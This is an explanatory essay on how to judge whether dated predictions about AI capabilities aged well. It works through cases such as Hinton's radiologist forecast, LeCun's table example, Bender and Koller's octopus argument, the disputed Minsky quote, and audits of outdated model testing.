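# How to judge whether a dated prediction about AI capabilities has aged well or badly

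## What a dated prediction about AI is, and the different ways it can be judged

A dated prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement from a known time about what AI systems can or will do, which people can check later. Researchers have made such predictions since the field began. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years and write music that critics would find beautiful, as Muehlhauser (2016) recounts in a study of old AI forecasts. People often say that such predictions have aged well or badly, which can mean several things at once.

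The example used to support a prediction can be judged separately from the argument behind it. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a sceptical prediction on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Yann LeCun*. He said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object lying on it moves too. But he believed that no text explains this, so a machine that learns from text would never learn it, even a "GPT 5000". (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models, then at GPT-3.) The example has aged badly, because GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered what happens to the object. In a later conversation with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun still held that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

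An older, optimistic prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the founding work on neural networks. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data. The United States now has about 10% more active radiologists than it had in 2016, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The prediction looks like a plain failure, and Hinton himself called it a bad one in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He also said that AI will end up reading nearly all scans, but much later than he had thought.

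### Language models, benchmarks, the frontier and elicitation

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to fill in or continue passages. In one version of the training, which LeCun described on the same podcast, developers remove about a tenth of the words from a sequence and adjust a neural network (a mathematical function with very many adjustable values) until it predicts the missing words well. For each gap, the network gives a score to every word in its dictionary, perhaps 100,000 in all, and the scores become probabilities. If the gap comes after "the cat is chasing the" and the scene is a kitchen, "mouse" should score high. Chatbots predict the next word instead of a missing one, and developers train them further on human ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Many newer models also take in pictures and use tools such as web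 search, which matters when judging old claims about machines that learn "only from text".

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One benchmark, SQuAD, consists of questions about short passages. In 2017 the researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added misleading sentences to those passages. The additions did not fool people, but the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) reports that a system from 2019 scored 69 on the same altered passages, making about half as many errors. A benchmark result therefore applies to a particular system at a particular date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within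 two years, meaning that the top systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

For judging old statements, the frontier is the set of the most capable systems publicly available at a given date. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it only as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a measurable definition, which is performance no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. That may suit an auditor, who wants to catch every powerful system, but it is too loose here. The system most likely to disprove a claim that AI could not do a task was the best one available at the time, and a one-year margin would let a judge pick a weaker one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds that the frontier also shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a system.

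Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, settings and effort that a tester uses to get a system's best performance. The same model may fail when it has to answer at once and succeed when it can work through the steps or run some code, so a failed test can be due to the tester as much as the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic papers report AI tests, gives separate scores for the tested model's capability, elicitation, and interpretation, which concerns the reader. It also makes allowances for authors who had no better option. For example, the first issue of the medical journal NEJM AI appeared in January 2024 with manuscripts from early 2023, when GPT-3.5 and the new GPT-4 were the most advanced models and no model had a reasoning setting. An out-of-date test is also not necessarily wrong, since a newer model might fail it too.

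### Kinds of claim

Most quotable predictions contain more than one claim, and the parts age at different speeds.

The simplest part is a report on present systems. LeCun told his interviewer that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. A report like this can be accurate and still go out of date within months. A forecast with a date, such as Hinton's five years, can't be judged until its deadline. A claim that something is impossible has no deadline, so waiting can never confirm it, but one clear success refutes it. Its scope therefore matters a great deal. LeCun's "never", for example, applied only to machines that learn from text. All three kinds of claim are capability claims, which concern whether AI can do some task at some time.

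A reason claim is about why a system succeeds or fails. LeCun's was that text holds only a tiny part of what there is to know about the world. Hinton's was that a machine can get far more experience than a radiologist, according to a commenter's slight paraphrase in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*.

Standard claims, which are about what should count as having a capability, cause more confusion than the rest. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside language. On that definition, a translation program works without meaning however good its translations are, so the argument is not a forecast of how well it will translate. Yet Bowman found papers that cited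 Bender and Koller as though they had shown that such systems perform poorly on tasks. One used their argument to motivate a change in training, after which the model still learned from form alone.

Advice is different from a prediction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his instruction to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but not on regulation, insurance or what radiologists do all day, which also affect whether hospitals need fewer trainees.

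### Five separate verdicts

A judge can put five questions to a dated prediction:

1. Was it true at the time?
2. Did the predicted event happen?
3. Did the reason hold up?
4. Was it a sensible judgement on the evidence of the time?
5. May people still cite it about today's systems?

Truth at the time applies only to statements about the present, and nothing that later systems do can change it.

Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on which of at least three events the judge has in mind. In 2016 he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is a claim about performance. In 2026 he remembered having predicted that radiologists would no longer be reading scans, which is about use. The online archive Boys Who Cried AI, under *Geoffrey Hinton*, quotes the sentence about performance but marks it incorrect because the number of radiologists has grown, which is about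 jobs. Sarma and colleagues make much the same distinction in forecasts of advanced AI, between capability, deployment and societal transformation. A program might read scans better than any doctor and still replace nobody, since the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. The deadline is also uncertain. Both the forum commenter and Quiroz-Gutierrez report that Hinton allowed for ten years, which would move the deadline from 2021 to late 2026.

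The reason for a forecast can still hold after the forecast fails. Hinton still says that the machines will keep improving because they are trained on far more data than any radiologist sees. But he now accepts that he overlooked how cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and that he was wrong to treat reading scans as the whole job. A forecast can also come true on time for reasons that the forecaster never thought of.

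The evidence on whether Hinton's judgement was sensible is mixed. Gans recalls that the other prominent researchers on stage did not object and that the argument seemed compelling. But when Gans and his co-authors later looked into what radiologists do, for their book *Prediction Machines*, they identified five roles that people would keep for some time. Hinton's own picture of the profession came from one former student, who only interpreted scans. It seems fair to say that he had good grounds for his view of image recognition but thin grounds for his view of the occupation, and that he could have found out what else radiologists do by asking. Anyone judging this now has to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

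Accurate old results mislead most when people cite them as evidence about present-day systems. Bowman quotes an award-winning 2020 paper that used Jia and Liang's result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems", although the systems Jia and Liang had tested were older than the training methods in use by then. Newer systems can do far better. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT, a model from 2018, does slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa gets 96% right.

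The table gives provisional verdicts on the four statements.

| Statement | True at the time? | Event happened? | Reason held up? | Sensible at the time? | Citable about today's systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang, 2017: added sentences mislead reading systems | Yes | No forecast | No reason at issue | Yes | Only after a new test |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: form alone cannot teach meaning | Yes, on one definition of meaning | No forecast | Yes, on the same definition | Yes | Yes, for learning from form alone; never as a claim about performance |
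| Hinton, 2016: deep learning will beat radiologists within five years | Not about 2016 | Not by 2021 | In part | Yes on images, doubtful on the job | No |
| LeCun, 2022: a model that learns from text will never learn that the object moves | Mainly about the future | A model answered correctly in 2023 | In dispute | Arguable | No |

LeCun's row is the least settled. A defender can reply that GPT-4's success does not refute a claim about text alone, because OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept pictures as well as text. A defender can also say that producing a correct sentence about a table is not the same as knowing how tables behave. This second reply adds a standard that was not in the 2022 remark, so it needs its own argument.

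### Why the judging matters

Claims about AI can influence decisions long after they are made. In 1966 an advisory committee reported to the US government that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. The government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser cites. Only the committee's first claim could be checked at the time, because the second was a forecast. Governments are not much better able to judge forecasts now. Sarma and colleagues warn that decision-makers rely on immature forecasting methods, with too few resolved forecasts (ones whose outcome is settled) to show how reliable the methods are.

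Researchers use old predictions to warn against both overestimating and underestimating AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) used the field's history of failed optimism, including predictions about self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, to argue that researchers underestimate how hard the problem is. Bowman worried about the opposite error. If researchers insist that a system does not work when a company can see that it does, the company will stop listening to them and may also ignore their correct warnings about bias.

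People also use past predictions to argue about whom to trust. In 2026 the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings both cited radiology to argue that AI can change a job without abolishing it. The example supports that point, but it is much weaker evidence on whether AI can read a scan or whether Hinton's next forecast deserves attention. Muehlhauser had encountered a more general argument, that AI has always been oversold and today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. When he read the best-known early predictions in their original context, he found real over-optimism, but he also found that later writers commonly exaggerate it. Predictions can also do harm outside these arguments. A radiologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed fears that talk of replacement will put medical students off a specialty that is already short of staff.

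The judge starts with the original words, their date and their context, and splits the statement into separate claims. Claims about the systems of the day are checked against the best of those systems, with good elicitation. For a forecast, the judge decides what would count as the event, then checks whether it happened by the deadline. If anyone has changed the standard since, the judge asks whether the change corrected a bad test or merely kept a claim from failing. Next, the judge evaluates the reason given for the claim, using separate evidence, and then sets the outcome aside to ask what a careful person could have known at the time. If the forecaster gave probabilities, dates or quantities, the judge scores them numerically. Before drawing any conclusion about the forecaster, the judge also looks at the rest of their record. Finally, the judge reports the verdicts separately and says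 which parts of the statement, if any, people may still cite about current systems.

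## Recovering what was claimed and separating its parts

Old predictions usually circulate as one sentence with a name, a year and a verdict. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (Boys Who Cried AI, 2026) lists them this way. To check such a verdict, a judge has to find where the prediction first appeared, its exact wording, and when the person said or wrote it. The judge also needs to know the kind of system the person meant, the deadline, the stated confidence and any conditions.

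Some of the archive's entries show how these details can go missing. One gives 1965 as the date of Herbert Simon's prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and so puts the deadline in 1985. Muehlhauser dates the prediction to 1960, which would put the deadline in 1980. Simon's chess prediction, as he published it with Allen Newell in 1958, was that a computer would be champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. People often leave out that condition, though it made no difference because the best programs of 1968 were well below master level.

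A more serious case is an entry for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The archive quotes him in 1996 describing how computing speed would grow after AI reaches human level. The quote contains no year, yet the archive counts the prediction as falsified in 2021. A reader would have to find the original essay to learn where 2021 came from. And if AI had not reached human level by then, the quoted statement was still untested.

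Stated confidence is just as easy to lose. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The archive lists this as falsified too, although his wording meant that it might well not happen. Other entries are closer to goals than predictions, and a team can miss a goal without having forecast anything. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving programme, said his team was committed to making sure that his son would not need a driving licence at 16.

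Sometimes there is no original statement to find. Miessler (2026), in *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, describes being accused of saying in 2023 that artificial general intelligence was six months away and that AI was sentient. Miessler remembered saying neither, and went back through ten years of dated writing to list the predictions in it. Miessler admits that choosing and grading one's own predictions inflates the score. A search of written work also can't rule out a spoken remark. It seems fairer to ask the accuser for the quotation than to ask the accused to prove that none exists.

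### The line attributed to Marvin Minsky

In November 1970, Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told him with "quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself.

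The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Marvin Minsky* entry quotes the first sentence, cites an interview in *Life* as the source, and marks the prediction as falsified in 1978. It doesn't mention that Minsky denied saying it. It also states that the prediction relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI (programs that work by hand-written rules), a reason Minsky doesn't give in the quoted passage.

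Muehlhauser found three accounts of the denial. The historian Pamela McCorduck writes that Minsky was angry enough to write a long rebuttal. Another historian, Daniel Crevier, writes that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". He said he had believed in "realism", as in his colleague John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years.

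The denial has weak points. Muehlhauser could not locate the rebuttal, and the earliest record he found of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's remark is from 1981, so Minsky may have been attributing a later view to his 1970 self. Minsky had also published optimistic predictions. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

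But Darrach is a poor witness. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described following Shakey down a corridor at about four miles an hour, but Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, told McCorduck that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. He also wrote that a suitably equipped Shakey could travel about the moon for months, but by Crevier's account it could barely manage a straight corridor. Even Minsky's optimistic published forecast does not support the number, because a generation is much longer than eight years.

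Darrach probably distorted or invented the line, though nobody can be sure without his notes. People who quote it should say that Darrach attributed it to Minsky and that Minsky denied it. Anyone who wants an example of Minsky's optimism can use the 1967 statement, which he published himself.

Even a careful secondary source can misquote a prediction, so its wording is also worth checking against the original. Muehlhauser's transcription has the machine "be able to educate itself" where the magazine has "begin to educate itself". That slip is harmless, but a similar one might matter in a prediction about what AI is able to do.

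### Words that change the claim

A sentence saying that AI can't do something may mean that it can't do it yet, or that it never could. Minsky (1982) made the meaning explicit in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, where he wrote that most people think computers will never really think, "Not now or ever". Few writers are so clear, but the reason they give often shows which meaning they intend. If someone says that a system fails because it is too small or has seen too few examples, the claim is about the present, since developers can change both. If they say it lacks something that no amount of text could supply, as in LeCun's example of the table, the claim covers every later system that learns the same way.

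"Current systems", "AI" and "language models" are ambiguous when no version is given. "Current" refers to when the author ran the tests, perhaps a year before publication, but a later reader may take it to mean the time of reading. The judge can replace the phrase with the names and dates of the systems tested. An author who tested one model but wrote about "AI" has made two claims. The tests provide evidence for the narrow claim about that model, but the broad claim about AI needs more.

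People also drop hedges when they quote predictions. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls saying that he knew of no principle to rule out superhuman AI, but was so uncertain about the timing that it could plausibly take thousands of years. Without the uncertainty, this becomes a forecast of thousands of years, which he never made. Even with the hedge, Aaronson says he was wrong not to consider more seriously that AI might begin to transform civilization within a decade.

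### Strict and charitable readings

Even with the full text, a judge may be left with two readings. A strict reading holds people to the ordinary meaning of their words, and a charitable one looks for the most defensible thing they could have meant. It is tempting to be charitable to one's own side and strict with the other, so the rules have to be the same for both:

1. Start from the ordinary meaning of the words at the time, or from the author's own definitions if there are any.
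2. Depart from it only on evidence from the same text, or from what the author wrote before the outcome was known. Treat later explanations as weaker evidence.
3. If two readings survive, judge both and report both verdicts.
4. Hold anyone who cites the claim to the reading that saved it.

In a sceptical 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Read strictly, this covers every program anyone will ever run on one. But as Muehlhauser points out, Dreyfus made clear elsewhere in the report that he meant computers programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. The second rule therefore favours the narrow reading, on which Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right. On that reading, the fourth rule means that nobody can cite those sentences as a prediction about neural networks.

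Context also changes how Simon's line about any work a man can do should be read. He went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs in rough, irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. That seems too generous, because Simon said that machines would be *technologically* capable of any work, and only then turned to what would make economic sense. A person can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine does better, if the machine's lead is even larger elsewhere. So the context shows that Simon wasn't predicting that machines would take every job, but he still predicted that they would be capable of any work a man can do, and that prediction failed.

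### A worked case: Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) objected to researchers who said that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language. The paper makes at least five claims, and different evidence would count against each, but people often cite it as if it made only one.

| What the paper claims | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
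|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 gives useless advice about a bear and fails at simple sums | Capability, one model | A fair test that GPT-2 passes |
| Simple arithmetic is beyond "any pure LM" | Capability, a whole class of models | One model trained only on text that can do it |
| A system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" | Capability, with no deadline | Hard to say, because the paper does not fix the test |
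| Form alone does not carry enough signal to learn meaning | Reason | Evidence that it does |
| To understand is to recover what a speaker intends to communicate | Standard | A better definition, but no test score |

Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent it can evoke. For example, *e* might be "Open the window!" and *i* the wish that somebody open a real window. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, connects each expression to its conventional meaning *s*, which stays the same in every context. Listeners work out *s* and then use what they know about the situation to guess *i*. Training text contains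 only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that a learner cannot reconstruct either relation from those alone.

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that systems that handle only form cannot understand under Bender and Koller's definition. To their credit, Bender and Koller stated the definition openly before using it. But the fact that intents lie outside language doesn't show that nobody could infer anything about them from a great deal of text. That step needs its own support, and their paper offers a thought experiment.

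Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, since the task requires connecting words to things. The philosopher John Searle, in contrast, assumes success in his Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese follows rules to answer questions in Chinese as well as a speaker would.

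So the paper does forecast behaviour, although, as Bowman pointed out, the definition alone implies no forecast. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that Koller repeated the forecast in a conference chat, saying that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. Bender emphasised what the octopus's input lacks, not whether it could fool A. Under the third rule, both readings should be judged. The story works as an illustration of missing input, but it is a very weak forecast because a sceptic can answer any success by asking for a more sensitive test.

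#### The same prompts on later models

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on a public demo of GPT-2 in December 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Longer prompts in an appendix led to nothing more useful, and GPT-2 got simple arithmetic wrong or did not answer it. These reports accurately describe what GPT-2 did, but they are less certain evidence of what it could do. As *To Dissect an Octopus* explains, GPT-2's training rewarded likely web text, not true or helpful text. People may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk", so a model that predicts text well could rate the false sentence as more likely, whatever it has learned about pigs.

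The boldest capability claim, also in the appendix, is that simple sums exceed "the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM". If "current" applies to the whole phrase, the claim is about the models of 2019. If it applies only to GPT-2, the claim covers every future model trained purely to predict text. The paper's main argument is about what such models can learn "in principle", which favours the wider reading.

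OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, after those tests and before the conference in July. The blogger Gwern Branwen ran several of the same prompts on it. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. It was a pure language model in the paper's sense. So the arithmetic claim was already false on the wider reading when the conference opened, and on the narrower reading it had gone out of date within about six months.

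The bear result is less conclusive. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out that roughly recalling official advice on bears is different from inventing a solution to a new problem, and that Branwen had to engineer the prompt to get the result.

Today's chatbots handle both kinds of prompt without coaxing, but they are trained to do more than predict text. A defender of Bender and Koller's paper can fairly say that chatbots are not pure language models and so do not refute it. The fourth rule then applies to the defender as well. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads the argument as implying that GPT-4 and Claude 3 would not truly understand language either. But Bender and Koller's paper defines a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings, so it can't support that conclusion without a further argument that the extra training makes no difference.

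#### Replies to the reason and the standard

One group of replies argues that text does contain the necessary signal. A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. Vision models do something similar with pictures. If the two sets are arranged similarly, researchers can find a mapping that takes the vector for "dog" close to the vectors for pictures of dogs. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) found this similarity and concluded that some reference to things emerges from training on text alone. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence against the octopus argument, reporting that mapped word vectors accurately retrieve visual concepts.

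These results make it hard to claim that text carries no information about how the world is arranged. They are less decisive against what Bender and Koller wrote. The researchers, not the language model, connect the words to pictures, and if they fit the mapping using known pairs of words and pictures, those pairs supply the link between words and things that the octopus lacked. The mapping also connects words to a vision model's vectors, whereas the paper defines meaning as the relation between language and a speaker's intent.

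In philosophy, this dispute is about how a representation comes to be about anything. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus story is most persuasive to people who assume that this requires causal or informational contact with the world. The alternative is structural correspondence. A street map can represent a town because its lines are related to each other in the same way as the streets. If that is enough, a model trained on text might represent coconuts without any direct contact with them. But one pattern can fit several things, just as a simple grid could map many towns, so something else must determine which one it represents.

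Other replies reject the standard. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating "understanding language" as one thing, and argues that the case against language models amounts to dualism, a defeatist position for an applied field. The first objection is stronger, because a position can discourage engineers and still be correct.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it refers to, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is only reference, a text-trained model's representations have no meaning unless they gain reference indirectly. If meaning includes sense, they arguably have some. Bender and Koller define meaning differently, in terms of speakers and their intents. Benchmark scores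 can't show which definition is right, so anyone judging whether Bender and Koller's paper was right about understanding has to say which one they are using.

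## Checking whether the claim was true when it was made

Some claims about AI did not age badly but were false from the start, because the best systems of the day could already do what the claims ruled out. Bender and Koller's claim about simple sums was, on the wider reading, already false when they presented the paper. People who quote such claims later tend to be too generous, saying that the claims were true when made and that later progress made them false. Optimistic claims can also be false from the start. A developer may announce that a system can do a job after seeing it succeed once in many tries, or on questions whose answers were in its training data.

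To check whether a claim was true when it was made, a judge has to reconstruct the test behind it. If the author relied on a general impression instead of a test, the judge can look for tests others ran in the same months.

### What to find out about a test

A product name doesn't always identify which model someone tested. In 2023 "ChatGPT" could mean GPT-3.5 or the much stronger GPT-4, depending on whether the tester paid for a subscription. Once the judge knows the model, they need to compare it with the best one available on the day of the test. Someone who says that AI in general fails at a task needs to have tested a model at or very near the frontier. Showing that AI can do the task takes only one system that succeeds.

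Settings and tools can matter as much as the model. When Bowman posted a draft of *The Dangers of Underclaiming* online, one commenter gave the example of Delphi, a model that researchers had trained to make moral judgements. The abstract of the Delphi paper listed Delphi's accuracy as 91% and GPT-3's as 52%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The commenter said that GPT-3 reached about 84% on the same test once the researchers reworded the prompt and added a few examples, but that the abstract didn't mention this. Someone who read only the abstract would underestimate GPT-3 and think Delphi's lead was larger than it was.

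The number of attempts can make a model look less capable or more capable than it is. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so five failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task. Twenty-five failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, since this model would fail that many times in a row only about 7% of the time. Some papers report "pass@k", which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right, and on that measure the same model scores 93% with 25 attempts. That seems fair when a computer can pick out the right answer, as a proof checker does, but much less fair when a person would have to find it among 24 wrong ones.

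Finally, the judge asks whether the task was solvable and the scoring was fair. Bowman objected to a popular kind of test set whose writers keep only the questions a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero on the finished test whatever its ability, and similar models will probably do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because people disagree about many language questions and the writers could keep only the ones where that person was in the minority.

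The opposite fault is contamination, when test questions or their answers appear in the training data. Researchers at Apple noticed a possible case in AIME, an American mathematics competition. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but the AI models did worse on it. One explanation is that the models' training data included some of the 2024 problems.

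### Old failures cited as current

Bowman used the word "underclaiming" for research writing that implies the best systems are much less capable than they are. The main example was later papers citing Jia and Liang's result as a fact about current AI. But underclaiming can also happen without any misquotation, because studying a model's flaws takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained language models, all from one 2021 conference. None looked at a model newer than summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years.

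Anyone who reads that literature as a whole will compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman also pointed out that researchers routinely repeat successes on each new generation of models but rarely retest failures. An old failure may therefore stand for years without anyone checking it.

The paper proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or a similar one. Bowman presented the paper at a conference in May 2022, and following this rule would have improved many papers since.

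In the draft, Bowman mostly blamed underclaiming on researchers' wish to counter hype. A commenter agreed that the papers were wrong but doubted this explanation, because academics also underclaim in fields without hype. The commenter suggested that researchers promoting a new method want older methods to look bad and the problem they solved to look real, and that researchers also copy citations without checking them. One of Bowman's own examples fits this explanation better, since it cited Jia and Liang's result to introduce a method meant to fix the problem. Researchers worried about hype would be unlikely to advertise a better AI in the same paper. Bowman replied that an earlier draft had covered some of these motives, and conceded that the published framing was a little too charitable to some authors.

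The motive doesn't affect whether a claim was true, but it can help a judge decide which claims to check. If the commenter is right, the least reliable statements about existing systems will often be in papers that introduce a replacement, and the claims in those papers about the new system may be too favorable.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

*Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, measured the problem on a much larger scale. Some of its figures changed between versions, so anyone quoting it needs to name the version. For the latest one, they searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. The search returned 112,303 papers, of which 18,574 had tested a named model on an applied task, in a field such as medicine, law, education or programming, and reported a numerical result. A language model sorted the papers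 and extracted the details, and two people checked a sample of its work.

To measure distance from the frontier, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available when the authors ran their test, minus the score of the best model they tested.

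The median gap was 10.45 points, nearly as large as the audit's estimate of about 12 points between one generation of a model and the next. The gap grew by 4.07 points per year. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was no better than GPT-3.5 or was identified only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5.

But the size of the median gap depends heavily on a guess about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit could read said when the test was run. For the rest, the audit assumed a date 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report test dates may be more careful than most, so the figure for all papers could be higher. Still, 3.52 seems the better guide to whether researchers were using old models at the time, because it relies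 on recorded dates. The median rises to 14.84 points if the audit measures each model against the frontier on the day of publication, so a model that was close to the frontier when researchers tested it can be well behind by the time anyone reads the results.

The abstracts make this worse. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of them state their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than the model tested, and this has become more common over time. The settings used are even harder to determine. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Among papers that tested such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts said whether the mode was on.

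Gringras and Salahshoor had expected papers with negative conclusions to test models that were further behind, but they found no clear difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the other direction, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to +0.20. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than they had planned, so the result is imprecise, but it gives a judge no reason to check sceptical papers more strictly than enthusiastic ones.

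They also propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test AI. The version printed with the audit treats three items as essential: the exact model version, the kind of capability claimed (for example, of frontier models or of a cheaper tier), and whether reasoning mode was on. The separate specification instead requires at least the model version and the test date, and the two minimums have not yet been reconciled. For judging old claims, any minimum should include the test date, because without it readers can't tell what the frontier was at the time.

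Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a paper can test a model behind the frontier and still reach a correct conclusion. Their audit can't show whether any particular paper would have reached a different conclusion with a better model. The gap between the tested model and the frontier is a reason to look for a newer test. If there isn't one, nobody knows whether the broad claim was true.

### A recent dispute: Apple's puzzles

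In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets hard enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

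For each puzzle size, the team collected 25 answers from each model and used a simulator to check every move. Models with a reasoning mode did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on harder puzzles. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were well below their output limit. Giving a model the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

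The models tested in the paper were a reasonable choice but not quite the frontier. The main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, because their developers let users see the models' reasoning, and some also used OpenAI's o3-mini. Although the abstract refers to "frontier" models, OpenAI had already released the full o3 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 when the paper appeared.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two more serious objections: the test didn't distinguish reasoning from the ability to produce a very long answer, and some of the puzzles had no solution. Its human author thanked Claude Opus for most of the writing, but readers can check the objections for themselves.

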